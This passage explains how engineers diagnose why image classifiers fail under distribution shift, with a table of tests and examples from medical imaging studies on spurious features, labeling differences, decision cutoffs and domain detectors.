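| Breaking the correlation at fixed size | Large gain | Little gain | A spurious feature that nobody measured may remain |
| Adding test-domain images with the old pairing at fixed size | Little gain | Large gain | The new images may break an unmeasured correlation or teach a different labeling rule |
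| Accuracy by group in the test domain | Errors mostly where the spurious feature suggests the wrong label | Errors in all groups with unfamiliar images | One group's images may be harder |
| Restoring the old spurious feature in misclassified images | Many answers become correct | Few answers change | Editing may make an image unfamiliar |
| Fitting a new last layer to balanced images | Large gain | Small gain | The images may add coverage, or a perfect correlation may have left poor features |
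| Training a classifier on the test domain | High accuracy | High accuracy | Low accuracy points to harder images or inconsistent labels, but also to too few training images |
| Training a detector to tell the domains apart | It may or may not succeed | It succeeds | The detector may react to irrelevant details |

An unmeasured spurious feature can reverse the conclusion of the two-by-two experiment. Suppose most of the training photographs of cats came from one website with sharper pictures, and the only spurious feature the engineers know about is the setting. Balancing the settings leaves the link between sharpness and cats in place, so accuracy barely rises. Adding night photographs from a single camera weakens that link, and accuracy improves. The engineers would conclude that the training set lacked night photographs, although the network had been using sharpness.

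Harder test images lower the accuracy of even the best possible classifier. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) separates this effect from the damage caused by the shift, using a simulation in which the best predictor for each test distribution can be calculated. With real images, the nearest substitute is a classifier trained on the test domain, like the one Gao and colleagues used for bird calls.

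Different labeling is easiest to detect when several people label the same images. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) used Shapley values to divide performance loss between labeling and scans for networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans from 53 patients. When the test used a different person's outlines, the method attributed an average loss of 7.4% in the overlap score to labeling and 1.6% to the scans. When the test used scans from a different center, it attributed 2.6% to labeling and 6.5% to the scans. It is plausible that labeling mattered more in the first case and the scans in the second, but the results varied so much between comparisons that the standard deviation exceeded the average in every case.

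Choosing new cutoffs is an easier check. In the experiment on eye disease, refitting the four cutoffs between disease grades on 200 labeled EyePACS images raised agreement from 0.524 to 0.597, recovering about a third of the drop from 0.746. *CalibCause* attributes this third to graders who draw the boundaries between grades differently. However, new cutoffs would also help if the unfamiliar cameras made the network's scores too high or too low.

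A bad cutoff can also make a classifier useless even when it still ranks images well. In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers built on four pathology models at a second hospital. Their AUC changed little, from 0.86–0.88 to 0.82–0.86. But at the original cutoff, the classifiers correctly left at most 7% of benign slides unflagged, down from about half. The researchers attribute the drop to differences in image acquisition, which moved the scores of benign slides closer to those of lesions.

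A changed disease rate can also require new cutoffs, so engineers need to know which change occurred. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that correcting for a changed disease rate can seriously harm a classifier if the images' appearance changed instead.

A domain detector can find a difference between domains that isn't the cause of a classifier's failure. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that detecting a shift doesn't show how it affects the model. If engineers suspect that a detector tells two hospitals' images apart by file compression, they can save all the images with the same compression and run both the detector and the tumor classifier again. If the detector can no longer tell the hospitals apart but the tumor classifier makes the same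 errors, compression explains the detector's success but not the drop in accuracy.
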